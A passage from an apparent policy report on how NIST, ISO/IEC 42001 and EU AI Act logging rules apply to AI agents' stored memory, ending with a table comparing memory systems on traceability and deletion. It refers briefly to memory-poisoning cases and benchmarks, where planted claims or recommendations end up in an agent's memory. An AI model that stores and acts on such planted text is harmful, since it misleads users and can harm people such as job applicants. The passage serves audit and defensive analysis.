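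The two best-known documents on the subject from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) apply to memory only by interpretation. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and advises organisations to monitor AI systems after deployment and plan for incidents. It does not mention session summaries or inferred preferences. A company could reasonably treat a poisoned memory as one of those incidents, but it could also follow the framework in good faith without considering memory.

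NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is more specific about logs. It calls for audit records that show what happened, when, where, from what source and with what outcome. Other controls cover how regularly the records are reviewed and how long they are kept. A log of model calls would need much the same things. But each organisation chooses which events to record. An organisation that logs sign-ins and permission changes but not writes to an agent's memory can satisfy the wording and still record nothing that would help in the Bedrock investigation.

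ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and independent auditors can certify that an organisation complies. Its controls include keeping event logs while a system is in use, documenting the data the system relies on, and recording where that data came from. These controls would cover derived memory if the organisation counts it as data, but the standard doesn't mention derived memory, and organisations can leave out controls if they justify the decision. A certificate is evidence that an organisation has a process for managing AI, but not that anyone can trace a particular memory.

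The EU AI Act's logging duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law sets a different rule.

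An ordinary travel or coding assistant would normally fall outside these duties. A hiring assistant that remembered a stranger's claim about an applicant would probably fall within them, and the creation of that memory looks like the sort of event Article 12 is meant to capture. This is an interpretation, because the Act doesn't specifically mention derived memory. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is half of the 365 days for which an agent on Bedrock can keep a summary. A regulator could argue that an appropriate period must be at least as long as the memory lasts, but the minimum doesn't guarantee this.

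Article 15 of the Act may also apply. It requires protection against attacks on training data, but text that an agent stores while in use does not fit that category well. It also covers systems that continue to learn after release and whose outputs may influence their later inputs. An agent that reads its own summaries meets the condition about outputs, but it is debatable whether it "continues to learn" when the model itself stays the same.

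The Act as adopted in 2024 applied the high-risk rules to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A company should take its deadline from the current amended law, because the 2024 text may give the wrong one.

### The cases side by side

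In the table, a source is traceable if someone with access to the store could find out who supplied the claim. Full deletion means removing an entry and everything the system derived from it, including copies in indexes and logs.

| Case | What is stored | Who can read it | Can its source be traced? | Can it be fully deleted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's background memory | A profile drawn from many chats | OpenAI; users see a summary of it | Partly, since the Sources feature shows some of what shaped a reply | Unclear; OpenAI doesn't say whether deleting a chat also removes what the memory learned from it |
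| Amazon Bedrock Agents | A summary of each session | Developers; users only if the developer shows them | To the session; to the web page only with saved traces or call logs | Developers can delete the summary, but must clear any logs separately |
| Planted recommendations | A note that a company is trustworthy | Users, where the assistant lists its memories | To a user message, but not to the company that wrote it, unless a record of the link survives | Users can delete the note, but later memories based on it may remain |
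| OpenClaw and Hermes | Notes, plus learned skills on Hermes | Anyone with access to the agent's files | Not reliably in the versions tested; OpenClaw has since added source labels | Users can delete files, but MPBench did not test for remaining copies |
| The five systems in MemoryDojo | Notes, facts, session records or blocks of text, depending on the system | The developer who runs the system | Best on Graphiti, which links facts to the original session; later copies may lead only to a harmless-looking task | Not tested; later copies would often survive if someone removed only the original |
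| Vector indexes | Embeddings, usually with their text | Whoever holds the index; vectors without text need a reconstruction attack | Only if the developer stored the source alongside | Only if the database erases the vector from disk and the operator also removes its text and copies |
| The deletion experiment | Raw messages, key facts or session summaries | The researchers; the simulated attacker could only question the agent | Yes, because the researchers had planted the markers | No exact markers came back once the team had also cleaned the summaries; other residue was not measured |
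| GitHub Copilot Memory | Facts about code, and user preferences | Repository owners can review facts; administrators can export preferences | Usually to a file and line for facts; sometimes to the user's words for preferences | Owners can delete facts, and unused entries expire after 28 days; GitHub has published no test for remaining copies |
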